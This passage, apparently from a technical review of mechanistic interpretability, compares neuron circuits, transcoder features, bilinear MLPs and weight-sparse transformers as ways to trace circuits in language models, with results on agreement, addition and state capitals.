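The next table compares these with other ways of scoring the two features. The last row shows how much the activation actually changes when we remove each feature and recalculate. Some sums differ slightly because of rounding.

| | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input times ordinary gradient | 0.68 | −12.93 | −12.24 |
| RelP without the half rule | 0.95 | −12.38 | −11.43 |
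| RelP | 0.48 | −6.19 | −5.72 |
| Actual effect of the feature | −0.43 | −6.45 | – |

RelP gets the total right and comes close for B, but gives A the wrong sign. So conservation doesn't guarantee that each contribution is correct, and researchers still need to check RelP scores by ablation. Arora and colleagues run all their final tests on the original model.

RelP can be much more accurate than attribution patching. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with exact patching on 100 pairs of indirect object identification prompts in eight models. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with exact patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. These scores are for whole MLP outputs, so they don't measure RelP's accuracy on single neurons.

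The advantage also depends on the task and the model. On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, where lower scores are better, RelP and plain attribution patching both averaged 0.08 for Llama 3.1, while integrated gradients over inputs averaged 0.10.

### Agreement with about 200 neurons

Arora and colleagues ran their main test on Llama 3.1 8B, using the same four kinds of sentence as Marks and colleagues. For each kind, they scored the nodes on 300 pairs of prompts, kept the highest-scoring ones and mean-ablated the rest. They measured the circuits' faithfulness and completeness on 40 held-out pairs. Each circuit used only one kind of node, so the neuron circuits contain no attention heads.

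About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, averaged over the four kinds of sentence. The model has about 459,000 neurons at every token, across 32 layers. The neuron circuits were about as small as those made of SAE features, although the SAE circuits could include error nodes. RelP needed only one backward pass, while integrated gradients used ten. Switching from integrated gradients to RelP helped the SAEs on MLP outputs only slightly and the SAEs on the residual stream not at all, so integrated gradients had put neurons at a particular disadvantage.

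A researcher can construct a pair like "The parents" and "The parent" only by already knowing which difference matters. Arora and colleagues therefore repeated the test with only the original prompts, replacing v(x′) in the formula with zero. Circuits made of neurons were still much smaller than those made of the alternatives, and RelP again needed fewer neurons than integrated gradients did. This makes the method usable on text that has no natural counterpart, but the test used the same sentence templates, and its measure still compared the two verb forms.

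The SAEs for Llama had eight times as many features as the activation vectors had dimensions, and a wider SAE might have produced smaller circuits. The team compared SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features on the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 and found that width made little difference to circuit size. In both the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions, neuron circuits were again far smaller than circuits of output coordinates and approached the performance of SAE circuits. This makes it less likely that the result depends on one poorly chosen SAE, although a fourfold range of widths in one model can't rule it out.

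A list of 200 neurons is short enough for a person to inspect, but a circuit also needs edges. To find them, Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons. They blocked the gradient at every MLP between the source and target neurons, so that an edge measures only the direct effect of one on the other. An edge's strength is the fraction of the target's activation that the source supplies, multiplied by the target's score. If the source supplies −1 of an activation of −4 and the target's score is 0.6, the edge's strength is 0.15.

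RelP edges gave more faithful circuits than edges from integrated gradients, but a circuit needed about 100,000 RelP edges to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%. The behaviour may therefore depend on few neurons but still involve too many connections for a person to follow.

### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also studied a behaviour with a known intermediate step, using the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Researchers at Anthropic had already traced this question with a CLT and found features for Texas between the input "Dallas" and the output "Austin". Arora and colleagues wrote 50 questions of this kind for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a version of the model trained to follow instructions. They attributed the sum of the five highest logits to the neurons and kept every neuron that accounted for at least 0.5% of it. They also removed 12 neurons by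 hand because these were active in every dataset and at many tokens.

For the Dallas question, this left 257 neurons. The team had automatically written descriptions of every neuron in the model and picked out 23 whose descriptions seemed especially meaningful. These fell into six groups: "Dallas", "Texas", "state", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The "Texas" group has only two neurons. The one in layer 6 belongs to the group when its activation is negative, and the one in layer 21 when its activation is positive. The descriptions of other neurons match their groups less exactly. For example, one neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston.

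The researchers tested each group by multiplying its activations by a factor between −4 and 4. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of a different state, as expected if these neurons carry the identity of the state and other neurons carry the instruction to name a capital. Scaling changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, all except "state". The researchers chose the factor separately for each group, so the experiment shows that the groups can control the answer, but not how much each one normally contributes.

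Arora and colleagues then tested a single neuron from the "say a capital" group on all 50 questions, with factors from 0 to 2. In most cases, they could change the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". They take this as evidence that the model has an internal step from states to capitals. But the neuron may do something simpler, such as raising the scores of capitals in general, while other parts of the model work out which capital belongs to which state.

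These results agree with the CLT circuit, although they come from a different model and from neurons instead of learned features. But the readable diagram covers only 23 of the 257 neurons, and people chose those 23 because they had readable descriptions. The other 234 also passed the threshold, and the diagram doesn't show what they do.

### Eighteen neurons and an attention head

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, describe an even smaller circuit and assign a role to each part. They studied Pythia-1B on sentences like "The keys to the cabinet", which should continue with "are" even though the nearest noun is singular. Their measure, the agreement gap, is the log probability of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one.

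They tested whether a circuit was necessary by replacing its activations with averages and measuring how much of the gap disappeared. They tested whether it was sufficient by replacing its activations with those from the sentence with the opposite subject ("The key to the cabinet") and measuring how far the model's preference moved towards its preference for that sentence. Unlike a test of circuit faithfulness, the sufficiency test leaves the rest of the model running normally.

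To find candidates, they ranked the neurons with RelP and added a few that looked important in an earlier analysis. They reduced 21 candidates to 18 by removing those that made the least difference. Together with one attention head, these form a circuit with three stages:

1. Ten neurons at the subject, in layers 1 to 12, respond strongly to plural nouns. Their activations are close to zero for singular nouns and for other words, so the circuit seems to treat singular as the default.
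2. An attention head in layer 13 carries the subject's number to the end of the phrase. A single direction within the head's output accounts for essentially its whole effect.
3. Eight neurons in layers 14 and 15 adjust the scores of the verbs. Three of them promote the correct form and five oppose it. Ablating those five widens the agreement gap by about 25%.

In the intact model, the average gap was 3.48. Ablating the circuit lowered it to 0.76, so necessity was (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48 = 78%. Swapping in the activations from the opposite sentence moved the gap to −2.29. A complete switch would have moved it to −3.48, so sufficiency was 83%. The same head with all the neurons in these layers and positions had 83% necessity and 88% sufficiency, but this used about 6,000 times as many neurons.

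The circuit leaves out some components that contribute to agreement. Yao and colleagues excluded the first MLP because ablating it damaged the model's predictions in general, and they suspect that it may construct the number feature. A second attention head and some neurons at the preposition also carry information about the subject's number. Choosing the circuit involved several judgement calls, and the researchers don't claim that it is as small or as effective as possible. All 18 neurons were also among the top 35 according to integrated gradients, so finding the circuit didn't depend on RelP.

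Arora and colleagues suggest that gated MLPs may have helped newer models keep their neuron circuits small. The Pythia circuit suggests that gating isn't necessary, since Pythia-1B has ordinary GeLU MLPs.

Training matters too. In saved versions of the model, the researchers counted how many top-ranked neurons at the subject they needed for both necessity and sufficiency to reach 50%.

| Training step | Neurons needed | Most important head |
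|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | Layer 15, head 7 |
| 5,000 | 83 | Layer 15, head 7 |
| 8,000 | 42 | Layer 15, head 7 |
| 18,000 | 21 | Layer 13, head 7 |
| 50,000 | 41 | Layer 13, head 7 |
| 143,000 | 31 | Layer 13, head 7 |

The model got 99% of the pairs right at step 2,000 and 95% at the end. Its behaviour hardly changed while the circuit became much smaller and moved to a different head. Many of the same neurons remained important, but they began to send their information through the new head.

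In ten training runs of the smaller Pythia-410M, the number of neurons needed also fell between step 2,000 and the end. The final number was between 6 and 58 in nine runs and 255 in the tenth, which had a setback late in training. So a model can perform a task well without a small neuron circuit for it, and circuit size can differ considerably between runs of the same architecture.

### How general are the edges?

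Even when circuits are small, the connection between two features through an MLP still changes with the input, which was the original difficulty. RelP fixes the sigmoid, the attention weights and the normalisation at their values on one prompt, and the half rule uses the neuron's current readings. In the gated neuron above, lowering the second reading from −2 to −4 would change A's contribution from 0.48 to −0.48.

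Dunefsky and colleagues had argued that such circuits make it difficult to draw general conclusions about a model. Arora and colleagues accept that circuits depend on the input, and their definition allows both nodes and edges to vary with it. They can still establish some generality by testing the same neurons on many prompts, as they did with the 50 questions about capitals. Such a test covers only the prompts in it, whereas a weight-based connection could suggest what to expect on others.

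Yao and colleagues found the Pythia circuit using one sentence pattern, then tested it on others. On 80 sentences from Wikipedia articles, necessity was 73% and sufficiency 82%, so the result isn't just a product of artificial templates. It also held for new subjects and new verbs. But when they added an adverb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", sufficiency fell to 42%. They suspect that the neurons in the last stage are specific to predictions made directly after a noun phrase. Nothing in the circuit itself indicated this limit, and they found it only by testing that change.

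### Can people interpret the neurons?

A neuron can be important to a behaviour and still be polysemantic. Arora and colleagues examined a circuit of 500 nodes for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars". One of its top neurons activates negatively on plural subjects in English, which makes sense for subject-verb agreement, but seems to activate positively mostly on plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. Another activates positively on the English word "it" and negatively on various Russian nouns and pronouns. Splitting each neuron by the sign of its activation separates some of these meanings, but the automatic descriptions still often fail to capture the neuron's role in the task.

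Addition shows the same problem. On 10,000 problems with numbers below 100, the team looked for neurons whose attribution distinguishes the last digit of the sum. They scored each neuron by the probability that its attribution is higher on a random problem with the chosen last digit than on a random problem without it. A score of 0.5 is chance, and both 0 and 1 mean perfect separation. For every digit, at least one neuron scored 0.9 or more. As a check, they looked for neurons that distinguish the remainder after division by 3, 7 or 9, which has no obvious use in adding decimal numbers. Those scores stayed between 0.4 and 0.6.

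These neurons play a clear and specific part when the model adds numbers, but their descriptions mention only numbers, dates or even the word "and". Someone who relied on these descriptions to understand the circuit would not learn that it contains a neuron for sums ending in 1. The researchers found these neurons because they already knew which property to look for.

Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that researchers need better ways to describe and group them. Their later clustering method, ADAG, addresses part of this problem. They still recommend trying neurons before learned features, because neurons require no additional training and introduce no reconstruction error. Their benchmark supports trying neurons before SAEs, but it did not include transcoders.

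## What do transcoder features add to neurons?

Arora and colleagues compared neurons with SAEs, but most attribution graphs use transcoders. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, October 2026) compares neurons with 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. It reports that many of the features active in later layers are close copies of single neurons. A researcher could use the neurons directly in those cases, so a transcoder's value depends largely on its other features.

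### Turning neurons into sparse features

A typical transcoder has a few dozen active features per token, whereas almost every neuron of a gated MLP has a nonzero activation. To compare them fairly, Shabalin and Piotrowski split each neuron into two units, one for its positive activations and one for its negative ones. On each token they keep the k units with the largest activations in the layer, usually 32, 64 or 128, and set the rest to zero. They choose by rank instead of using a fixed threshold because the threshold that keeps the same number of units differs between layers. In Qwen 3, it grows about tenfold from the early layers to the late ones.

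Each unit also needs an encoder and a decoder vector like those of a transcoder feature. The decoder is simply the neuron's output vector, with its sign flipped for the negative unit. The encoder is less obvious, because a gated neuron reads the residual stream along two vectors. With g for the gate reading and p for the other one, the slope of its activation is, as before,

σ′(g) p w_gate + σ(g) w_up

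When g is large, σ(g) is close to g and σ′(g) is close to 1, so the gradient of the activation is approximately p w_gate + g w_up. If g and p are also similar in size, the activation strengthens mainly along w_gate + w_up when p is positive, and along w_gate − w_up when p is negative. These two directions are used as the encoders.

For the SwiGLU neuron from earlier, with g = 3 and p = −2, the activation becomes more negative fastest along 2.18 w_gate − 2.86 w_up. If the two vectors are perpendicular and equally long, this direction has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with w_gate − w_up. With p = −0.5, the activation is weaker and the similarity falls to 0.83. The encoders therefore describe strong activations better than weak ones.

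### Replacing the MLPs with their top neurons

Ameisen and colleagues used thresholded neurons as a baseline. The neurons did worse than transcoders at reconstructing the MLP outputs and at preserving the model's predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski got the same result on Gemma 3 4B when they pruned the neurons and changed nothing else. The reconstruction error exceeded the variance of the output, so always predicting the average output would have been more accurate. They suspect this has to do with an extra normalisation step that Gemma 3 applies after each MLP.

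They then added a linear correction to the pruned output y of each layer:

ŷ = W_recon y + b

W_recon starts as the identity matrix. Training lowers both the reconstruction error and the KL divergence between the predictions of the replacement model and the original. With this correction, the neurons had a lower divergence than the transcoders, and the same was true in other models. Their reconstruction error was still higher. Adding a linear shortcut from the layer's input, like the one in a skip transcoder, reduced this error further but did not improve the predictions.

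These results are compatible with the earlier ones, because Ameisen and colleagues tested neurons without a correction. The correction doesn't make circuits harder to trace, since each neuron still writes a fixed vector, W_recon w_down,i instead of w_down,i. But it gives the neurons an advantage, because its training directly targets the model's predictions and the paper describes no similar step for the transcoders. The experiment shows that a few dozen neurons per layer carry most of what the rest of the model needs, but it leaves open whether they would beat transcoders that were tuned the same way.

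The results for attribution graphs are more mixed. On 30 prompts, with 10 to 100 active units per token, the Gemma Scope transcoders had higher replacement scores than the neurons, but TopK transcoders did not. Graphs of neurons can still lead to useful interventions. In a version of Gemma 3 27B, Shabalin and Piotrowski used one to find 41 neurons related to apologies and expressions of distress. They tested the model by giving it impossible puzzles and repeatedly rejecting its answers. When they multiplied the neurons' output weights by −4, the share of conversations that a language model rated as clearly distressed fell from 66% to 31%, while scores on two general benchmarks did not change.

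### Detecting concepts and word pairs

Transcoders have many more units than MLPs, so one would expect them to have more units for specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this on 113 classification tasks, including sentiment, programming code and toxic language. For each task, they chose the unit whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a classifier on that unit. They scored the classifier by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

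In Gemma 3 4B, neurons averaged 0.877 and transcoder features 0.849. Neurons also scored higher in the other eight model-transcoder pairs. When the classifiers could use 16 units instead of one, the gap in Gemma narrowed, with neurons at 0.919 and features at 0.907.

The tasks on which transcoders beat neurons were consistently about word pairs, so the researchers built a larger test from 1,500 pairs such as "social security" and "prime factors". The negative examples contained only one of the two words. With a single unit from the first layer of Gemma 3 4B, transcoder features scored 0.988 and neurons 0.891. The text that most strongly activated the chosen unit contained the word pair for 75.6% of the transcoder features and practically none of the neurons.

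A neuron can therefore help to detect a word pair without representing it, for example by responding to something that often occurs with the pair. The same caveat applies to the neurons' higher scores on the 113 tasks, because a high AUC does not prove that a neuron represents the concept. But the transcoder's advantage depends on how it was trained. In Qwen 3 4B, the features of a transcoder that was also trained to reconstruct the output from shorter versions of its feature list matched only 21.7% of the pairs, and those of an ordinary TopK transcoder matched 2.6%.

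To compare interpretability, Shabalin and Piotrowski gave the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 ten excerpts that activate one unit and ten that activate another, then asked it which unit a further excerpt belonged to. When the excerpts came from each unit's strongest activations, the model did about as well with neurons as with Gemma Scope features. When they came from the whole range of activations, it did noticeably worse with neurons. Ameisen and colleagues also observed that neurons are easier to interpret at higher activations, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that thresholded neurons can match learned features on standard benchmarks. Keeping only the most strongly activated neurons avoids many of their mixed meanings, but it leaves the weaker activations unexplained.

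### Features that copy neurons

When Shabalin and Piotrowski built graphs of the same model from neurons and from transcoder features, many nodes seemed to have a counterpart in the other graph. They define a neuron feature as a transcoder feature whose encoder and decoder both match those of the same neuron with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7. This is far above chance, since in Gemma 3 4B the best match for a random vector among a layer's 20,480 units would be only about 0.08. In most of the transcoders, the neuron features also form a cluster clearly separate from the other features.

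The table shows how common they are two thirds of the way through the Gemma 3 models, with a threshold of 0.6. All four transcoders have about 262,000 features in that layer.

| Model | Share of all features | Share of activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |

The values in the second column are much higher because neuron features fire more than ten times as often as other features. The result is weaker with a threshold of 0.7 and an average over the second half of each model. Neuron features then make up more than half of the activations in seven of the 13 transcoders, and between 14% and 48% in the other six. In attribution graphs, they account for about 40% or more of the nodes in the last third of the layers, but at most a third of the nodes in the first third.

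Even a neuron feature can fire at different times from its neuron. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, a typical neuron feature is active about a third as often as its neuron ranks among the 32 strongest neurons. The feature may therefore pick out a narrower set of contexts in which the neuron's meaning is clearer.

### Do the other features match anything in the MLP?

If a transcoder feature doesn't copy a neuron, it may combine several neurons in a way that reflects how the MLP works. It may also just be a convenient pattern for reconstructing outputs. To find out which, Shabalin and Piotrowski first compared the transcoder's Jacobian with that of the MLP. They measured the cosine similarity between the two matrices:

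Σ_ij A_ij B_ij / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

A and B are the two Jacobians, and ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of A's squared entries. In Olah's toy example with three inputs, the MLP's Jacobian had 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, while the memorising feature's Jacobian had 1s in all nine entries. Their similarity is 3 / (√3 × √9) = 0.58, although the MLP and the feature produce the same output on the memorised vector.

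In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the full transcoder and its neuron features alone each had a Jacobian alignment of about 0.3, while the remaining features together reached only about 0.05. The full transcoder's score is low because a few dozen features can't reproduce a Jacobian that involves 10,240 neurons. The top neurons, without any trained correction, matched or exceeded the transcoder in late layers and came fairly close to the best possible score for that number of units.

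The measure somewhat favours neuron features, because the MLP's Jacobian is a sum with one term per neuron, and a feature that copies a neuron copies one of these terms. The Jacobian also describes only the effect of very small changes in the input. A feature for "social security" might correctly predict what the MLP adds when the phrase appears, but misrepresent the effect of such small changes. Low alignment is therefore evidence against using such features to trace what happens inside the MLP, but the model may still use the concept.

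#### Training the same dictionary twice

A second test is whether a feature reappears when training starts from different random weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025) ran this test on SAEs in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They paired the features of two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible, and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder each had a similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's. Two SAEs with 131,000 features for an MLP in Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of them. Two smaller SAEs for Pythia-160M shared 42%.

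The features found in only one SAE were often interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in the other SAE had no clear meaning. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE provides one useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of the model's features. The overlap between SAEs increased with longer training and decreased with SAE size. SAEs with ReLU and a penalty on the sum of activations were more stable than those with TopK.

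Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated the test with pairs of TopK transcoders for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. The percentages in the last column are calculated from their counts.

| Features in the transcoder | Features found in both runs | Of these, neuron features |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 (78%) |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 (67%) |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 (62%) |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 (48%) |

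With 256,000 features, 89% of the neuron features reappeared, but only about 3% of the others did. Making the transcoder four times as wide added just 1,600 stable features.

The pattern was different for a transcoder with JumpReLU, the type used in Gemma Scope. About 67,000 of its 262,000 features reappeared, but it had only 13,000 neuron features, so at least 54,000 of the features that reappeared were not copies of neurons. Nobody has explained what these are. The paper's claim that most reliably learned features are neuron features therefore holds mainly for its TopK transcoders.

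Stability is also an imperfect test of whether the model uses a feature. Two training runs could both memorise a frequent phrase, as in Olah's example, even if the model has not. Conversely, if a concept varies continuously, two runs might divide its range at different points, and neither set of features would be wrong.

#### Distance from the starting weights

Training starts from random encoder vectors. In a TopK transcoder with 262,000 features, the trained encoders of features that matched a neuron had a median similarity of about 0 to their starting vectors. The median for the other features was 0.48, while two unrelated vectors in Gemma's 2,560 dimensions would typically have a similarity of around 0.02. Much of the direction of these other features' encoders is therefore left over from the random start. In a JumpReLU transcoder, most features that still fired had moved far from their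 starting vectors, whether or not they matched a neuron.

A transcoder's features can also match neurons because of its starting weights. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a transcoder whose encoders started in neuron directions. After training, 92% of its encoders had a similarity above 0.5 with a neuron, compared with 11% after a random start. It also reached the same loss faster than the randomly started transcoder and had fewer features that never fired. But an encoder that starts near a neuron and stays there is not strong evidence that training favours that neuron.

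In another experiment, they trained a second gated MLP to imitate one from Gemma 3 4B. It had the same number of neurons, 10,240, so it could in principle have copied them all, but only 72.6% of the original neurons had a match at the end. Training can thus fail to recover a neuron even when the imitator has room to copy it. So if a transcoder has no feature for something, that is weak evidence that the MLP doesn't compute it.

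### Adding numbers and months

The clearest case of transcoder features that match neurons is addition in Llama 3.1 8B. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied questions like "What is six months after August?" They found that the model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later turns 14 into February. When they inserted the part of the residual stream that represents the sum in "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February.

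The sum appears at the MLP of layer 18. To find the neurons responsible, Feucht and colleagues measured how much of each neuron's output vector lies in the 16-dimensional subspace that represents the sum:

ω = ‖Rᵀ w_down‖ / ‖w_down‖

The columns of R are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the subspace. A random vector would score about 0.06. Only 28 of the layer's 14,336 neurons scored above 0.4. Setting these 28 to zero lowered accuracy on addition problems from 95% to 24%. Setting all the other neurons in the layer to zero lowered it only to 86%.

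The activations of the 28 neurons rise and fall as the sum increases, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. For 18 + 4, the neurons with period 10 indicate a sum ending in 2, and those with period 2 indicate an even number. No single neuron represents 22, but together the groups narrow down the sum. Two neurons track whether the sum is odd or even, and without them the model gives more probability to neighbouring numbers. This resembles the trigonometric account of addition that attribution graphs of Haiku had not recovered.

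The researchers had to define the intermediate sum in advance to find these neurons, but methods that take less work can also find many of them. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) ranked neurons by multiplying each one's activation by the gradient of the most likely token's log probability. The 40 highest-ranked neurons included 17 of the 28 for ordinary addition, and 14 of the 15 that Feucht and colleagues had linked to weekdays.

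Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for transcoder features that write to the same subspace. They searched three transcoders and found the most, 87, in one with about 131,000 features. Of these, 63 had a decoder similarity above 0.7 with one of the 28 neurons. These 63 also responded to pairs of numbers much as their matching neurons did. Shabalin and Piotrowski then subtracted the features' contributions from the MLP's output.

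| What they removed | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.3% |
| The 28 neurons | 23.6% |
| All 87 features | 30.6% |
| The 63 features that match neurons | 75.2% |
| The other 24 features | no noticeable change |

The paper describes the 24 weaker matches as artefacts of training. Only ten of them fire on addition problems, and removing them alone has no noticeable effect. But removing them together with the other 63 lowers accuracy from 75.2% to 30.6%, so they seem to carry some of the same information as the 63 and to matter when those are missing. If so, the transcoder has divided the work of 28 neurons among more features without making it easier to understand. The search also favoured neuron features, because it looked only for features that write where the neurons write.

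### Line breaks and the colour red

Researchers at Anthropic had found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that track how many characters a line of text already contains, which helps the model predict where the line ends. To look for similar features in Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski broke passages of *Pride and Prejudice* into lines of fixed width and recorded how active each feature and neuron was at each position in the line. Seven of the eight layer 20 features with the clearest peaks had a neuron that peaked at about the same position. But across all layers, only 27 of the 142 features with a peak were neuron features, although the search also included features with quite broad peaks.

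In a third case, a transcoder separated meanings that the neurons mix. The prompt asks Gemma 3 4B to translate "красное", the Russian word for "red". Three neurons in layer 22 are active on the Russian word, and none stands for red alone:

- Neuron 5039 responds to "red" and to "transparent".
- Neuron 7405 responds to many colours and to the word "color".
- Neuron 10102 responds to "red", "ted" and "teddy".

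A TopK transcoder has two features whose strongest activations are all on the word "red". Their decoders are approximately weighted sums of neurons. For one of them the main part is

0.68 × neuron 5039 + 0.38 × neuron 7405

With two more neurons that have small weights, the sum has a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the decoder, compared with 0.73 for neuron 5039 alone. The combination makes sense because "red or transparent" and "some colour" have red in common. Other features of the same transcoder cover neuron 5039's other meanings, such as visibility and transparency in communication.

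The transcoder graph has a node for red, whereas a reader of the neuron graph would have to infer from three ambiguous nodes that the model is representing red. But this comparison covers a single prompt, and the result depends on the transcoder. The Gemma Scope graph of the same prompt contains only features that match the three neurons, and one of these features mixes red and transparent, as its neuron does.

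Shabalin and Piotrowski also designed a transcoder that has to split neurons in this way. Each neuron has 16 features, which can fire only when that neuron is among the strongest in its layer. In their test, this constraint raised the share of unexplained variance by only 0.026. Such a transcoder could keep a clear link to the model's own neurons while separating their meanings.

### Untested models

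The main comparison covers dense base models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, mostly on English text. Language models did all the interpretability ratings, and people did not systematically check them. The general tests of the features' faithfulness used only the Jacobian, so they don't show how well the features predict the effects of larger interventions.

Many newer open models replace the single MLP in each layer with a mixture of experts, which is a set of many small MLPs and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. A layer can therefore have far more neurons than a layer in a dense model that uses similar compute. In Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, each layer has 131,584 neurons, or about 263,000 units after splitting by sign, which is roughly the number of features in a typical transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore advise against using transcoders for mixture-of-experts models.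 They trained two transcoders for the Qwen model. The one initialized with random weights had features for only about a quarter of the neurons, and the one whose encoders were initialized to neuron directions had features for 44%.

Neurons could also become more specialised as their number grows. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which also uses experts, the text that most strongly activated the chosen neuron contained the word pair in 20.1% of cases, compared with almost none in Gemma 3 4B. But a preliminary look at attribution graphs suggested that neurons within an expert may still mix several concepts. An expert that processes every token also seems to account for much of the influence in these graphs, and its neurons are largely polysemantic.

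## Can a model be built so that its circuits are small?

Transcoders and neuron circuits are both used on a model that has already been trained, and nothing in that training kept the model's circuits small. A researcher who can train a new model can try to make its circuits smaller by using a different nonlinearity in the MLPs or by limiting each neuron to a few connections.

### Changing the nonlinearity

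In *Softmax Linear Units*, from 2022, Elhage and colleagues replaced the usual activation function with

SoLU(z) = z ⊙ softmax(z)

where z holds the inputs to all the neurons of a layer. Softmax turns these inputs into positive shares that add up to 1, so the neurons compete with one another. In a layer of four neurons, the inputs (6, 0, 0, 0) give about (5.96, 0, 0, 0). The inputs (3, 3, 3, 3) form a vector of the same length, but they give only 0.75 for each neuron. A model therefore loses most of a feature's strength if it spreads the feature over several neurons.

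In blinded tests, the share of neurons for which people could quickly form a clear hypothesis rose from 35% to about 60%. But the new function made the models worse at prediction, and the team had to add layer normalisation after it to restore their performance. The normalisation scales weak activations back up, so a feature spread thinly over many neurons can still reach the rest of the model. Elhage and colleagues concluded that their change may make some features easier to interpret by making others harder to find.

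Bilinear MLPs drop the elementwise nonlinearity altogether. They are gated MLPs without the function σ:

MLP(x) = W_down((W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x))

Each neuron's activation is now simply the product of its two readings. If we read the output along a direction v, we get

v · MLP(x) = Σ_i (v · w_down,i)(w_gate,i · x)(w_up,i · x) = xᵀ Q x

with Q = Σ_i (v · w_down,i) w_gate,i w_up,iᵀ

The sum still runs over every neuron in the layer, but it has no switches that depend on the input. The matrix Q contains only weights, so a researcher can add up all the terms once, before running the model on anything. (Since xᵀQx doesn't change if we replace Q with the average of Q and its transpose, we can take Q to be symmetric.)

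Suppose x contains the features A and B with activations a and b and directions u_A and u_B. The reading is then

a² (u_Aᵀ Q u_A) + 2ab (u_Aᵀ Q u_B) + b² (u_Bᵀ Q u_B)

The slope with respect to a still changes with b, but the three numbers in brackets are the same for every input and determine the reading for any a and b. If the first and last are 0 and the middle one is 0.5, the reading is ab, so the downstream feature responds only when A and B are both present.

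A symmetric matrix can also be split into perpendicular eigenvectors q_k with eigenvalues λ_k, so that

xᵀ Q x = Σ_k λ_k (q_k · x)²

For the reading ab, this gives ¼(a + b)² − ¼(a − b)². If only a few eigenvalues are large, a few squared terms describe what mainly determines the output, however many neurons the layer has.

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) developed this analysis in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*. In a small language model trained on children's stories, they used the weights to find a circuit for negated sentiment, in which a feature for "not good" depends on the interaction between features for negation and for positive words. They also used an image classifier's weights to construct patterns that make the classifier misread digits.

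Using bilinear MLPs seems to sacrifice little performance. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), Shazeer compared MLPs with equal numbers of parameters by their log perplexity on held-out text, where lower is better. The bilinear version scored 1.648, compared with 1.636 for SwiGLU and 1.677 for the ordinary ReLU version. Depth is a harder problem, because the simple matrix describes only one layer at a time. One bilinear layer computes a quadratic function of its input, but two in a row compute a function of degree four and three a function of degree eight, with attention and normalisation in between.

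### Holding most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, kept an ordinary nonlinearity and removed most of the connections instead. They trained small transformers, similar to GPT-2, on Python code. In the sparsest ones, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

After every update, the training procedure keeps the entries of each weight matrix that are largest in absolute value and sets the rest to zero. Suppose a matrix may keep two of its four entries, which are currently 0.90, −0.05, 0 and 0. If the next update changes them to 0.88, −0.03, 0.04 and 0.01, the procedure keeps 0.88 and 0.04, so a weight that was zero replaces one that wasn't. This can happen because the gradients cover all the weights, including those at zero. The models start out dense, and the number of weights they may keep falls gradually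 over the first half of training. Each neuron usually keeps at least four, because a neuron with fewer is likely to stop working.

Zero weights remove most terms from the sums over neurons that make a dense MLP hard to trace. Take a layer with 8,192 neurons in which one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, and assume that training places these weights at random. The probability that a given neuron connects a given input coordinate to a given output coordinate is one in a million, so on average fewer than 0.01 neurons connect the two, and almost all of the sums are exactly zero. A post about the method, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, calls this its big advantage, because the interactions are guaranteed to contain no interference weights. Interference weights made it hard to read general connections from cross-layer transcoders.

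The zeros also give meaning to the individual coordinates of the residual stream, which Gao and colleagues call channels. One can't rotate these coordinates freely, as one can in a dense model, because a rotation would make most of the zeros nonzero. The models also use mild activation sparsity, keeping only the largest quarter of the values at each node location.

### How pruning finds a circuit

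Gao and colleagues use very fine-grained nodes. Each node is one neuron, one query, key or value channel of an attention head, or one residual channel at the point where a sublayer reads from it or writes to it. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The smallest possible MLP circuit has three nodes and two edges, with one neuron reading from one channel and writing to another.

They wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations of a piece of code. To find the circuit for a task, they learn masks much as Edge Pruning does, but on nodes instead of edges. Each node has a number τ_i that decides whether its activation x_i passes:

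x_i → x_i × H(τ_i)

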